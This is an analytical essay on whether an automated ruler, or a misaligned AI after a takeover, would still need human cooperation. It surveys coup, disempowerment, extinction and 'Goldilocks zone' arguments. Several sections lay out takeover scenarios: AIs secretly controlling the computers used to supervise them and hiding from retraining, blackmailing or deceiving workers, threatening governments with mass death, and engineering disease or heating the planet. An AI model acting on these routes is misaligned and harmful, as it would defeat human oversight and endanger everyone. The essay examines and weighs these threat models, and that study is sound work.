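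Attacks without infantry are possible but much less routine. In July 2026 an unmanned boat carried an armed robot to a Russian-held shore, where it landed and opened fire. A larger assault that autumn, with 28 armed robots and no soldiers, failed against Russian drones, according to *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers* (Axe, 2026). Machines can sometimes take prisoners too. The Ukrainian minister Mykhailo Fedorov, quoted by the Lowy Institute, said unmanned systems had led more than 100 Russian soldiers to surrender during one winter. Those soldiers were in a war zone and presumably feared for their lives, so their surrender is weak evidence that machines could search a block of flats for one man who has done nothing visibly wrong.

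Most of these robots are remote-controlled vehicles. The head of one robotics company, quoted by Bidochko, estimates that at most 1 percent of the systems in combat are truly autonomous. Each extra drone generally needs another operator. Ground robots are harder to automate than aircraft because, as an AI executive told The Strategist, the terrain is full of obstacles. For now, the robots do more to keep soldiers out of danger than to reduce the number needed. Ukraine's stated aim is not to replace soldiers, according to the Modern War Institute.

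### Offices and factories

Administration should be easier to automate, since much of it consists of reading and writing. But officials also have to decide whose complaint is fair, and errors can cause resistance. Amsterdam built a system to detect welfare fraud and found in testing that it was more likely to wrongly flag foreigners. The city abandoned it after several audits. A ruler who did not care about fairness could have kept it, but would still have had to deal with the people it wrongly accused.

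The International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.7 million industrial robots in factories at the end of 2024, while the world's workforce is more than 3.5 billion people. Most of these robots stay in one place and repeat one task. Humanoid robots could in principle use the tools and buildings that people use, and manufacturers are now shipping them in quantity, though estimates of how many vary. For the first half of 2026, *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) gives two worldwide estimates, 19,100 and more than 22,000. *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (Liao, 2026) reports that the head of a Chinese industry body claimed more than 40,000 for China alone. Some humanoid robots now work on trial factory lines, which is still far from running an economy.

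### A ruler who needs no one's cooperation

In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar begin, as La Boétie and Sharp did, with the fact that even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers. They then suppose that AI surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons design and hacking, and that robots can replace soldiers and labourers. In that case, systems that obey one person could replace all the people a dictator now depends on.

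Armies would probably adopt such systems because they feared falling behind their rivals. The three researchers describe several ways in which one person could then gain control of them:

- A head of state, as the formal commander of the army, could insist that the machines follow his orders.
- The head of an AI company could secretly train them to be loyal to him.
- Someone with far better hacking tools than everyone else could take them over.
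- Someone could build a robot army in secret, since there would be no human workers to report it.

The new ruler could ignore a general strike, because AI would do the strikers' work. He could even replace the allies who had helped him. Unlike La Boétie's tyrant, who had to share his plunder with a long chain of people, he would not have to share with anybody.

The argument is strongest on seizing power. Coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces did not intervene, so an army would not have to be fully automated. Holding a country takes much more. To do that without human help, the ruler would need machines for every row of the table above, which, according to the paper, requires AI far more capable than that of 2025.

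*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar outcome without a coup or any AI that plots against people. It argues that governments serve their citizens partly because they need them, and could serve them less as that need disappears. Soldiers and police restrain a government in two ways. They may overthrow it, or let others do so, if it does too much harm to the people they come from. They can also refuse particular orders, as units or as individuals, as the security forces did in Leipzig in 1989 when they let the crowds pass.

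Automation weakens both restraints. Machines have no relatives in the crowd, and a commander whose machines do as they are told doesn't need soldiers who are willing to carry out the order. Better surveillance could also let the government break up protests before they grew large enough to test anyone's loyalty. This could happen without any leader planning it, since each government might automate its forces gradually to save money or keep up with other countries.

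But some of soldiers' power to refuse could be built into the machines that replace them. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend training military AI to reject illegal orders, and suggest that autonomous weapons might be barred from ever firing on a country's own citizens. A machine trained this way might refuse more reliably than a frightened conscript. Whoever controlled the training would then decide which orders the machines refused, and that might be a handful of people instead of several hundred thousand soldiers.

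### The intelligence curse

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine apply the same reasoning to money in their essay series *The Intelligence Curse* (2025). Governments and companies invest in people's health and education partly because they profit from those people's work. If AI did the work more cheaply, they would lose that reason, much as some oil states neglect citizens whose taxes they do not need. Drago and Laine want to prevent this by spreading AI that makes individuals more productive and by strengthening democratic institutions. Kulveit and colleagues also draw the comparison with resource-rich states, as does Forethought.

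The comparison with oil is only a mild warning, since oil seems to have done more to keep dictators in power than to create them. AI could have a larger effect because a ruler with capable enough machines would not need to keep guards and officials content, as a ruler funded by oil must. AI could also replace work across the whole economy, so fewer citizens would have another source of bargaining power.

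### Repairs, hacking and informers

Machines that replace soldiers still need people to maintain them. The Modern War Institute reports that Ukraine and Russia have both moved repair workshops and engineers close to the front. One Ukrainian brigade was losing two to five ground robots a day in late 2025. When robots are lost faster than they can be replaced, soldiers have to do their work. Ukraine says it hit more than 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026 and forced Russia to use troops and armoured vehicles for supply runs (Vivdych 2026, *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026*). The Ukrainian General Staff's count is lower, at 3,213 since 2022.

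Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar would answer that the AI they have in mind could also build and repair the robots. That is a fair reply about the final stage of automation. Before then, a ruler who has replaced his infantry could still depend on mechanics, and an AI trying to take power might face the same difficulty.

Opponents can also attack the connection between a machine and its controller. Since mid-2026 Russia has been jamming the satellite signals that many Ukrainian robots rely on, and Bidochko notes that losing its video link can strand a vehicle in a crater. Greater autonomy would reduce this weakness but create others. Forethought warns that if one company's AI designs most military systems, those systems may share flaws that let a single hacker disable or capture much of an army. Human armies rarely fail so completely. Even the Indian mutiny of 1857 was largely confined to one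 of the East India Company's three armies. The proposed remedy is to buy from several independent suppliers, much as empires recruited soldiers from groups that distrusted one another.

Local people's knowledge may be the hardest thing for machines to replace. A camera can show that two men met, but a neighbour may know that one of them hides rifles for the other. The Sons of Iraq were valuable because they already knew who belonged to al-Qaeda. Lyall and Wilson argued that armoured vehicles cut soldiers off from such people, and an army of robots might have even less contact with them.

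This objection has limits too, because an AI could speak every resident's language, answer messages at any hour and pay for tips without anyone seeing a soldier at the informer's door. People might find that safer than talking to a patrol. But they would still want protection if the insurgents found out, and the ruler would need armed people or machines nearby to provide it.

### Policing eight billion people

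A rough calculation gives an idea of the scale of controlling everyone on Earth. It is not a forecast. At the old American planning figure of 20 security personnel per 1,000 inhabitants, 8 billion people would require

8,000,000 thousand × 20 = 160 million personnel.

The world's armed forces and paramilitaries had roughly 27 million members in 2020, according to the World Bank. If there are about 3 police officers per 1,000 people worldwide, they add another 24 million. The total of 51 million is about a third of the requirement, and those people now serve nearly 200 governments.

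The stock of robots is smaller still. Counterpoint, a market research firm, counted more than 38,000 humanoid robots shipped in the first nine months of 2026, according to Vedomosti's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026). The requirement is more than 4,000 times as large. All the world's industrial robots, even if they could leave their factories, would amount to about 3 percent of it. Small aerial drones are much more common, and Ukraine alone made around two million in 2024. They can watch a street or kill someone in it, but they cannot search a house, and many fly only once.

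The number needed is much smaller under different assumptions. A machine that never stopped could replace three guards who each work 56 hours a week. The number would fall further if better surveillance halved the force and if people resisted as little as the Japanese did in 1945, when about 5 soldiers per 1,000 people were enough.

| Assumptions, each added to the one before | Force needed |
|---|---|
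| 20 per 1,000, people working shifts | 160 million |
| Machines working all 168 hours of the week | 53 million |
| Surveillance halves the force | 27 million |
| 5 per 1,000 instead of 20 | 6.7 million |

The last row understates the force a ruler would need, because the 5 per 1,000 leaves out Japan's own police and officials, who kept working. Machines also need charging and repair. If those took a quarter of the time, the figure in the second row would rise to 71 million.

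Production could also grow quickly. Counterpoint counted nearly four times as many humanoids in the first half of 2026 as in the same period a year earlier. If about 54,000 ship in 2026 and annual shipments quadruple every year, the cumulative total passes 160 million in 2032. If shipments only double each year, it does so in 2037. Few industries have kept up such growth for long, and shipment figures don't show whether the robots can do police work competently.

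The number of operators matters as much as the number of robots. If each of the 53 million machines in the second row needed its own operator around the clock, three shifts would take 160 million people, as many as the machines had replaced. If one person could supervise 20 machines, 8 million operators would be enough.

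## The argument that a misaligned AI would never need to govern people

Policing the whole world with 160 million people or machines makes sense only for a ruler who wants eight billion people to obey. Some researchers expect a misaligned AI to have no use for their obedience. It might take over the planet without ever having to collect a tax or find out who was hiding a rifle. Their reasoning comes down to four steps:

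1. Conquerors govern people because they want labour, taxes, territory or security.
2. An AI with enough machines of its own needs neither human labour nor human taxes.
3. It can get territory and security by killing people, confining them or ignoring them.
4. So it does not have to govern anyone, and the shortage of manpower that has limited human conquerors would not limit it.

The list of motives fits most conquests in history, but an AI might want something else from people. Developers train AI systems partly on human approval, so a system could end up with a goal that involves people in some distorted way. It would then have to keep them alive and manage them.

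The claim about labour is easier to defend. *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that people would only slow down a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human. Its example is chess, where a player working with a computer beats a player without one but loses to a computer playing alone.

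A misaligned AI might gain more by taking people's resources than by trading with them, even though, as economists might object, a stronger party can still gain by trading with a weaker one. Suppose a worker produces goods worth 10 a day, and lives on land and energy that machines could turn into goods worth 50. An AI would gain more by taking the land and energy than by trading with the worker. *The Problem* (2025), a statement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares work, makes the same point with horses, which people largely replaced once they had cars. This applies to an AI that already has its own mines, factories and power stations. How long it would need human workers before then is a separate question.

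The argument depends most on the claim about security. Machines can replace workers and taxpayers, and an AI can use territory whether or not anyone lives there. But as long as people are alive and free, they might switch off its computers or build a rival AI. It could respond to that danger by killing, confining or ignoring people, and these options would take very different amounts of force.

### Hundreds of millions of copies

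In his 2022 Cold Takes blog post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky argued that AIs could defeat humanity by sheer numbers. He set aside why they might attack and asked only whether they would succeed. By defeat he meant that people could all be "killed, enslaved or forcibly contained". Enslaving or containing people means ruling them, so Karnofsky was not claiming that AIs would have no need to govern.

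He assumed that the first AI able to do any job a person can do from a computer would arrive around 2036. Training it would take 10^30 arithmetic operations, and running one copy would take 10^14 operations per second. The computing power used for training could therefore run the system for

10^30 ÷ 10^14 = 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years.

That is enough to run about 300 million copies for a year each. Karnofsky compared this with the American armed forces, which are less than a hundredth as large, and with the world's working-age population of about 5 billion.

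The result is sensitive to his inputs, which he adapted from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. He assumed that running each copy would take about a tenth of the computing power in the report's central estimate. Changing only this figure to the central estimate would reduce the number of copies to 30 million. Karnofsky noted that using all the report's central estimates would make the number larger, presumably because training would also take far more computing power. *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (Denain, Ho and Sevilla, 2025) made a similar estimate for existing hardware and concluded that OpenAI could run tens of millions of digital workers, but only on the narrow set of tasks that AI could do at the time.

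Three hundred million copies would be more than enough to operate 53 million police robots around the clock, but somebody would still have to build the robots. Karnofsky also assumed that AIs everywhere would work together against people, including the AIs that people relied on for defence. He expected them to start by finding somewhere they could not be switched off, perhaps with the help of human allies they had bribed, deceived or threatened. An AI still looking for such a place would need human collaborators as much as Cortés did.

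### Dying as a side effect

Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI could kill everyone without treating people as enemies. Soares told the Clearer Thinking podcast that if AIs do not care about people and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect". In *So there’s at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, another supplement to the book, they call this the most likely result of rushing to build superintelligence. MIRI's statement describes machines that build more machines, with their heat and waste making the Earth uninhabitable within months.

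Soares (2023), in *But why would the AI kill us?*, argues that an AI that surrounded the sun with energy collectors would freeze the Earth without touching anyone. An AI could also burn plants and animals for fuel. He recalls, without having recently checked the figure, that burning all the living things on a square metre of land yields about as much energy as ten days of sunlight there. If so, the AI would have little reason to burn them for energy unless it were in a great hurry.

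If people die this way, manpower hardly matters, because nobody is trying to control them. But Soares adds that people who have built one superintelligence could build another, and he thinks killing them would be much easier than watching them all closely enough to prevent it. "Why leave clever antagonists at your rear?" he asks. The difficulty of controlling people, which has often defeated human conquerors, would then be a motive for killing them.

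In the discussion below the essay, one commenter answered that an advanced AI society could field several AI police for every person. Three per person would be 24 billion machines, 150 times the number required by the old American planning figure. A civilisation that had spread across the solar system might easily supply that many, but an AI that had just beaten the world's armies with a few million robots would have nowhere near enough.

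In the same discussion, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, said that killing most people might be the easiest way for a weak AI to win a conflict, but that a very powerful one could make itself almost perfectly safe from people with less than a trillionth of its resources. If he is right, people would be in most danger from an AI that could defeat them but could not yet spare the resources to keep itself safe from them.

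### What each outcome requires

Killing, confining and ignoring people make very different demands on the AI, but the argument treats them as interchangeable. People might also lose their influence without any conflict.

| Outcome | What happens to people | Control the AI needs |
|---|---|---|
| Extermination | Everyone dies, on purpose or as a side effect | None afterwards, but possibly a large campaign first |
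| Confinement | Survivors live in shelters, reserves or simulations | Constant guarding and supply |
| Neglect | People keep some territory and the AI uses the rest | Enough to prevent attacks and rival AIs |
| Loss of influence without conflict | People live much as before but decide nothing important | Ordinary government |

An AI that exterminated people would not have to govern them or tell insurgents from civilians, but the extermination itself could take a huge force. The campaigns that removed the Cherokee, Herero and Chechens used at least 150 personnel for every 1,000 people targeted. At that rate, an attack on eight billion people would take 1.2 billion soldiers or robots. An AI could avoid needing such a force only if it used methods of killing that require few machines on the ground, or if its industrial activity killed people.

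Confining people requires controlling them. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), describes an AI that boils the oceans while keeping humans alive in a shelter. The shelter would need food, air and repairs, and the AI would have to stop the residents from sabotaging it. At 20 guards per 1,000 people, confining everyone would again take 160 million guards, but confining a million survivors would take only 20,000, which would give the AI a reason to keep few people alive.

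Greenblatt also considers uploading, which means scanning people's brains and running them as software. Whoever controlled the computer would need no guards. He counts uploading as death unless the person consents or would be fine with it on reflection.

In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales imagines a form of neglect in which humanity keeps most of the Earth's resources while AIs build a civilisation across the rest of the galaxy. The AIs might leave people alone because they cared slightly about them, or because people had weapons that could survive a first strike and be used to retaliate. The AIs would still have to make sure that nobody built a dangerous rival. Bales suggests that restricting a few technologies might be enough, much as governments do now. That is a narrow kind of government, and it would take fairly little manpower if the forbidden technology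 required large computing centres, because these are harder to hide than rifles.

The scenario in which people lose influence without conflict involves the most government and the least force. *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit and colleagues, describes how this could happen as institutions stopped needing people. Courts, police and tax offices would keep working, but AIs would make more of the decisions. An AI at the top of such a system would be in roughly the same position as MacArthur's headquarters in occupied Japan, and most people might obey it out of habit.

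### The price of sparing people

In his notes, which he calls low-effort and very speculative, Greenblatt also estimates how many people would die if misaligned AIs took over. He expects about 50 percent of the people alive at the time to die, and he puts the chance of extinction at about 25 percent. He leaves out cases where AIs gain power by making deals with humans and mostly keeping them. He considers three causes of death.

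| Cause | Chance of extinction | Wider toll |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | 25% chance that a large share of people die; about 30% die on average |
| AIs that want to kill people or drastically alter them | 4% | 8% chance that many die |
| The takeover itself, including efforts to hold on to power | 5% | About 25% die on average |

The figures for the takeover assume that industry has not already killed everyone. Together, the causes give roughly the 25 percent chance of extinction. Greenblatt expects about 35 percent of people to die in the other 75 percent of cases, so the expected share of people who die is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35, or about 51 percent.

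He doesn't expect industry to kill more people, because he thinks keeping humans alive would probably delay the AIs' expansion by less than a month and use well under a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach. A billionth of the world's present annual output is about $100,000. Christiano thought the share could be as low as a trillionth, or about $100 a year of present output. Christiano observed that most human societies would spend much more than that on many goals, such as protecting the environment or respecting gods they are fairly sure do not exist.

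A very slight motive to spare people could therefore save most of them from being killed by industry. Greenblatt thinks there is an 85 percent chance that AIs would have such a motive, either from their training or because someone else, such as an alien civilisation, might reward them for sparing people. He also sees a 20 percent chance that it would not be enough, for instance because the AIs were too impatient to wait a month or were racing one another to expand. The chance that a slight motive exists and is enough is then 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68, or about 70 percent. Small adjustments, such as for AIs that care a great deal about people, raise this to about 75 percent.

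The 85 percent figure is the weak point in this calculation. Soares thinks getting an AI to care even slightly about people is almost as hard as aligning it fully, and one reader of Greenblatt's notes put the chance at no more than 10 to 15 percent. Using the midpoint, 12.5 percent, gives 0.125 × 0.8 = 0.1, which would leave a 90 percent chance that industry kills a large share of humanity.

Yudkowsky and Soares add in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* that an AI's slight concern for people could take forms that people would hate. The AI might separate people to stop them from killing each other, alter them to suit its own tastes, or hold them forever to the values of the 2020s. Yudkowsky and Soares offer these as illustrations and consider all of them unlikely. But an AI that did any of these would govern people more closely than any human ruler has.

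The small sacrifice involved in sparing people also matters less during a conflict. Although a month's delay would barely affect a secure AI, an insecure one could lose everything by letting an enemy live. Greenblatt accepts that a slight motive to spare people would do little to stop an AI from killing them to win or keep power. He notes that sparing people could sometimes help an AI keep human allies for a while.

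### Whether people would fight back

John-Clark Levin replied in 2026 that survival at an AI's mercy would be unstable. People who could see that the oceans were about to boil would resist desperately. Either they would stop the AI before it had a decisive advantage, or it would exterminate them to remove the threat. Levin therefore expects an AI to kill either very few people or nearly everyone. Armies, hospitals and power grids keep deaths down until they fail, and then deaths rise very quickly. Levin compares this to airliner accidents. Most of them kill nobody, but about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board.

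Levin estimates a 29 percent chance that AI kills everyone or leaves only a tiny fraction alive in zoo-like conditions, an 8 percent chance that it kills between 1 and 99 percent of people, and a 63 percent chance that it kills fewer than 1 percent. These figures include futures in which AI never takes over. If it does take over, Levin expects about 89 percent of people to die, compared with Greenblatt's 50 percent.

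The 89 percent figure seems to leave out takeovers in which hardly anyone dies, such as a gradual loss of influence. Levin may have reached it by taking the 63 percent to cover only futures without a takeover and assuming that about half of humanity dies in the middle group. The expected share of people who die in a takeover is then (29 + 4) ÷ (29 + 8), or 89 percent.

History partly supports Levin, since massacres have often driven people to resist. But resistance also requires weapons, organisation and some confidence that others will join, and the Union army kept hungry, hostile towns quiet by stationing troops in them. An AI could also offer places in its shelters to people who obeyed. Many would probably accept, as people under other conquerors have, but the AI would then be governing them, because it would have to decide who had obeyed.

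Greenblatt's estimate is also easier to reconcile with Levin's view than it looks. He expects 35 percent of people to die in the cases without extinction, but that figure is an average over many possible outcomes, so it doesn't depend on an AI stopping after it has killed a third of humanity.

### Power to act and power over people

An AI could become very powerful without people losing anything, just as a researcher who cures cancer gains wealth and influence while everyone else gains too. Bales distinguishes this power to do things from power over other people, which always leaves someone subject to it. The usual argument that AIs will seek power is about the power to do things, since money, energy and machines are useful for almost any goal. The argument needs further steps to show that people would end up worse off.

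Bales describes three ways a misaligned AI could harm people: it could dominate them by controlling what they do without any right to, deprive them of what they need to build decent lives, or leave humanity with no say in the course of civilisation. Only domination requires controlling people. An AI that took nearly all the land and energy would do the other two kinds of harm without giving anyone an order, which supports the view that it would not have to govern. But Bales thinks an AI would be likely to go that far only if its goals had hardly any limit in time or scale, and he considers it an open question whether any AI will have such goals.

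In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) doubts that AIs would seek power at such a cost to others. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness and other people's welfare. He asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up research if it were a superintelligence told to cure cancer as fast as possible. It said it would not and explained why that would be wrong.

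MIRI responds to this kind of evidence by arguing that an AI can pass an ethics test without having human values. A system gives up nothing by refusing in a chat, so we can infer little from the refusal about what a far more capable AI would do with real power. Thorstad is still right that the usefulness of power doesn't show that an AI would wipe out humanity to get it, but the argument about governing assumes an AI that would.

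Even an AI that wanted something from people might prefer to trade for it. People would retaliate against an attack, using whatever AI systems they still controlled. If there were several powerful AIs, people might ally with some of them against the others. Bales notes that trade can also be a way of controlling people, but it takes fewer soldiers.

Bales thinks an AI would have two reasons to seek power over people: to use their labour and to protect itself from them. Both apply only if the AI is strong enough to rule people but weak enough to need or fear them, a range he calls the "Goldilocks zone". If AI improves gradually, it will probably pass through this zone. But Bales thinks the zone may not exist, because any AI that could overpower humanity might already have nothing to gain from people's labour and nothing to fear from their anger.

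An AI inside the zone would have the same motives as a human conqueror and might face a similar shortage of manpower. It could then bargain with people or, as Soares fears, decide that killing them was easier than guarding them.

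## Where an AI might still depend on people

Bales's "Goldilocks zone" may well include the years before machines can run an economy without people. Until machines can do that, any AI depends on computers that people power, repair and eventually replace. If an AI killed or drove away those people, it would soon stop working.

In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) tried to define the point at which this dependence ends. She calls AI systems self-sufficient if they, together with their chips, power plants, factories and robots, could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely after every human suddenly died. An AI that exterminated humanity before then would also destroy itself. But Cotra thinks an AI might take over the world and keep control of it while people still did important physical work.

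### The work behind AI

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, an interview in the magazine Asterisk, Cotra and the technology journalist Timothy B. Lee debated how soon machines could do all this work. Most of the examples in the table are theirs.

| Work | What people still do |
|---|---|
| Power | Run power stations, repair overhead lines, build new plants |
| Data centres | Put up the buildings, replace failed servers, pull cables through crawl spaces |
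| Chip making | Keep each machine at the right settings and fix it when it stops |
| Mining | Extract metal ores and the very pure quartz that goes into chips |
| Transport | Drive lorries, load and unload them |
| Supporting the workers | Grow food, treat the sick, supply water and housing |

Cotra guesses that it takes tens of millions of people to sustain today's AI systems, and Lee agreed. These people are also widely scattered. Lee points out that if a factory needs a metal from a mine in Chile, somebody has to be at that mine, even if a robot does 99 percent of the job. So an AI would need control or cooperation in many countries at once, because it could not gather its workers in one guarded town.

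Some of the workers would also be very hard to replace. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears, leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the factories, because much of the knowledge is in the heads of a few thousand people in Taiwan who know what each machine needs.

### How long the need might last

Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI could exist within five years and will more likely than not exist within ten. Lee sees less than a 10 percent chance that it will exist within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10 to 20 percent chance that it never happens.

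Lee bases his forecast on how slowly earlier robots spread. Six years before the debate, he visited a company whose small delivery robots already worked well on a university campus. The company is now much larger, but its robots are still not everywhere. Humanoid robots would have to be cheap, durable and easy to repair, and he expects that going from a good prototype to hundreds of millions of them will take 10 to 20 years. Until then, he thinks, companies will usually find it cheaper to bolt a simple robot to the floor and pay a person to bring it parts.

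Cotra thinks software limits robots more than hardware does, and AI is improving quickly. Companies are short of chips, so they have a strong reason to train AI on what the Taiwanese technicians know. A capable enough AI could also relearn a lost skill from textbooks and by trial and error. She sees another possible route through tiny self-reproducing machines based partly on biology. Lee accepts that this might work but thinks it could take decades to develop.

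Suppose AI now needs 20 million people. If that number halves every year, it falls below 10,000 after 11 years, roughly in line with Cotra's forecast. If it halves every five years, reaching that level takes 55 years, close to Lee's median forecast.

Lee said that a rapid rise in the number of humanoid robots, even mediocre ones, would be a sign that he was wrong. Shipments rose quickly in 2026, but he worries most about running costs and repairs, which are hard to judge from shipment figures.

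Both forecasts also assume that people keep automating in peacetime. A war between an AI and humanity could destroy the factories that make robots, and the AI would then need people for longer.

### Why Lee thinks physical work protects people

Lee had argued earlier in his newsletter that controlling the world requires manpower, infrastructure and natural resources, and that a rogue AI would start with none of them. In the discussion below the article on Understanding AI, he responded to Karnofsky's idea that AIs could build enough weapons to overpower civilisation. He asked what an AI would do with a trillion dollars and the software equivalent of a million workers.

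A misaligned AI would need a permit for its first large factory almost anywhere in the developed world, and local officials would want to meet the chief executive. It would have to hire thousands of skilled people, some of whom would work out that they were making killer robots and report it. An empty island would need a port and an airport before building could start, and somebody would notice the deliveries. Small secret workshops could make rifles but not the heavy equipment needed for a world war. Lee concluded that governments would stop any such project long before it became a global threat, and that people should keep AI away from weapons and vital infrastructure.

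This is a good argument against an AI that has to build its own army, but a much weaker one if people build the army for it.

The researcher Carl Shulman described how that could happen in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*. In his scenario, AIs secretly gain control of the computers that people use to supervise them, then keep working as normal. Rival countries, each afraid of falling behind, order huge numbers of robots and automate their armed forces. The work has the required permits, and the workers have no reason to be suspicious. Eventually, the automated army disobeys an order.

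An AI that waited like this would avoid nearly all the old manpower problems, because it would not have to recruit, guard or pay anybody. It would have to stay hidden instead, possibly for years. Shulman thinks this would be far harder than any human conspiracy, because people constantly test AI systems and retrain them to remove behaviour they dislike. Even an AI that could hide well might have reason not to wait, since its developers could replace it with a newer model with different goals.

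### Paid, forced and deceived workers

An AI that could not wait would have to get people to work for it, and readers of Lee's article suggested several ways. It could earn money from remote jobs and use it to hire people. It could break into someone's email and blackmail them. Or it could take over computer systems that people already trust, such as those that direct staff picking and packing orders in large warehouses.

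Hired helpers can change sides. In Algeria, the harkis' employers feared this, and it happened to Belhadj's employers. Helpers may also ask for more once they realise how much depends on them. A government could offer an informer money, immunity and protection, but an AI with no territory could offer only money. Hired criminals are also limited in what they can build. Shulman says nobody is going to create a national army by stealing tens of billions of dollars.

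Forced workers need guards who are willing to do the job. Cotra raises the possibility of people wearing head cameras and earpieces while doing unskilled work under an AI's direction. Lee thinks such a society could become possible a decade or more before robots can do everything, though he hopes people would refuse to live in it. The cameras would replace many overseers, since the AI could watch every worker at once, but someone would still have to find the workers who took off their earpieces. Cameras would also be less useful in a chip factory, where a technician could make a small deliberate error that nobody would notice for weeks.

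Deceived workers need no guards until they find out, but the risk that one of them will find out and report it grows quickly with their number. If each worker independently has a one in 1,000 chance of doing so, the chance that none does is about 90 percent for 100 workers, 37 percent for 1,000, and less than one in 20,000 for 10,000. These figures are only illustrative, because real workers talk to one another and the police might not believe the first report. Still, deception looks much better suited to a small task than to running a power grid against its owners' wishes.

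### Threats and surrender

Shulman thinks an AI that moved early could get much of its human help from governments. If it could credibly threaten mass death, governments would have to deal with it as they deal with a nuclear power. They could destroy its data centres only by risking the lives of most of their citizens. The AI might ask only to be left alone while it built machines that could survive without people. It could also promise to treat humanity well, though nobody could tell whether the promise was true.

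A misaligned AI could also offer rewards. A country that had fallen behind in AI might provide workers and land for data centres in return for advanced technology. Patel doubted that any government would be foolish enough to accept. Shulman answered that each government would worry that another would accept first. He compared such countries to the conquistadors' local allies, but an AI that made its allies' weapons much more accurate would need fewer allies than Cortés did.

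Patel then raised insurgency, noting that the Taliban and the Vietcong outlasted the United States despite having old weapons. Shulman replied that American forces could destroy any fixed position in both wars but, under the legal and moral limits they accepted, could not suppress violence between individuals. An AI might not accept such limits. It could also listen through billions of smartphones and track everyone individually, so he thinks a rebellion would have no chance once governments had surrendered.

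He is probably right that surveillance on that scale would make organising much harder. But people can leave their phones at home, and somebody still has to make the arrests. An AI that won by persuading governments to surrender would at first have to rely on those governments' police, and each officer would have to decide whether to obey.

Early on, people would also know where the AI was. Shulman describes large data centres as easy to find and vulnerable, which he thinks is a reason to expect an AI to act secretly at first. An AI would be much safer if it had a few remote sites with enough equipment to rebuild an industrial economy from scratch, because it could then risk a war that destroyed everything else. With present technology such a site would have to be enormous, because so many industries contribute to a single chip.

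### How hard it would be to kill everyone

In May 2025 RAND published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a report on whether an AI that wanted to exterminate humanity could do it. Michael Vermeer, who led the work, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* He and two colleagues began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people seemed too numerous, adaptable and widely spread. They then tried to disprove the hypothesis using three scenarios.

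- **Nuclear war.** Even if an AI fired all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter would probably leave survivors. The team found no plausible way for this to cause extinction.
- **Engineered disease.** The team could not rule this out. But a disease that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could be enough for the species to recover. The AI would have to find the communities that had isolated themselves.
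- **Deliberate heating of the planet.** Extremely powerful greenhouse gases could make the Earth uninhabitable. The AI would have to organise production on an industrial scale and hide it, and the team was unsure what AI would add to such a plot.

The team concluded that an AI would need four things: the goal of causing extinction, control over key physical systems, the ability to persuade or deceive people into helping, and the ability to keep running without them. The last two are in tension because the AI would need human helpers at first, then have to keep running after they died. In the disease scenario, according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, the team expected the infrastructure that AI now relies on to shut down once enough people had died.

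The study covers only three methods, all fairly close to existing technology, so it does not test Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that people would die as a side effect of a vast machine economy. It is more informative about an AI that attacks before it has such an economy.

Even after killing nearly everyone, that AI would still have to control the survivors. The United States used about six men for every Seminole in Florida and still did not remove them all. At that ratio, hunting 800,000 survivors would take 4.8 million soldiers or robots. Modern sensors would reduce the number, but the survivors would be spread over the whole world. The AI could instead confine them, which would require guards, or tolerate them and keep watch in case they rebuilt.

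The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns on existential risks, thinks RAND asked the wrong question. In *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, it points out that conquerors seldom kill all their subjects. The German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940 killed about 1,150 people, roughly 0.01 percent of the country's 9 million, and the Netherlands surrendered. Once an AI was in control, the group argues, it could take as long as it liked to exterminate people, and could order some to kill others.

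This is a fair criticism of the study, and it is consistent with Shulman's view of surrender. But it also means the AI would have to govern people in the meantime. When the Netherlands surrendered, most of its officials and police stayed at work, and the Germans relied on them for years. Like other conquerors, an AI in that position would depend on people's obedience, at least until its machines could replace them.

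### Whether an AI would prefer a deal

Matthew Barnett, of the AI start-up Mechanize, thinks a misaligned AI would be more likely to trade with people than to fight them. If AIs could own property and earn wages, they could buy much of what they wanted. A takeover might fail, and each ally the plotters recruited would raise the risk of exposure. Barnett also expects AIs to respect people's property for selfish reasons. Newer models will eventually make every AI obsolete, so an AI that helped rob one outdated group would set a precedent for its own treatment. He has put the chance that misaligned AI directly causes extinction at about 5 percent if transformative AI arrives this century.

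A commenter on *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* adds that conflicting goals do not by themselves cause wars. Simple economic models often assume that people care nothing for one another, yet people in these models still trade.

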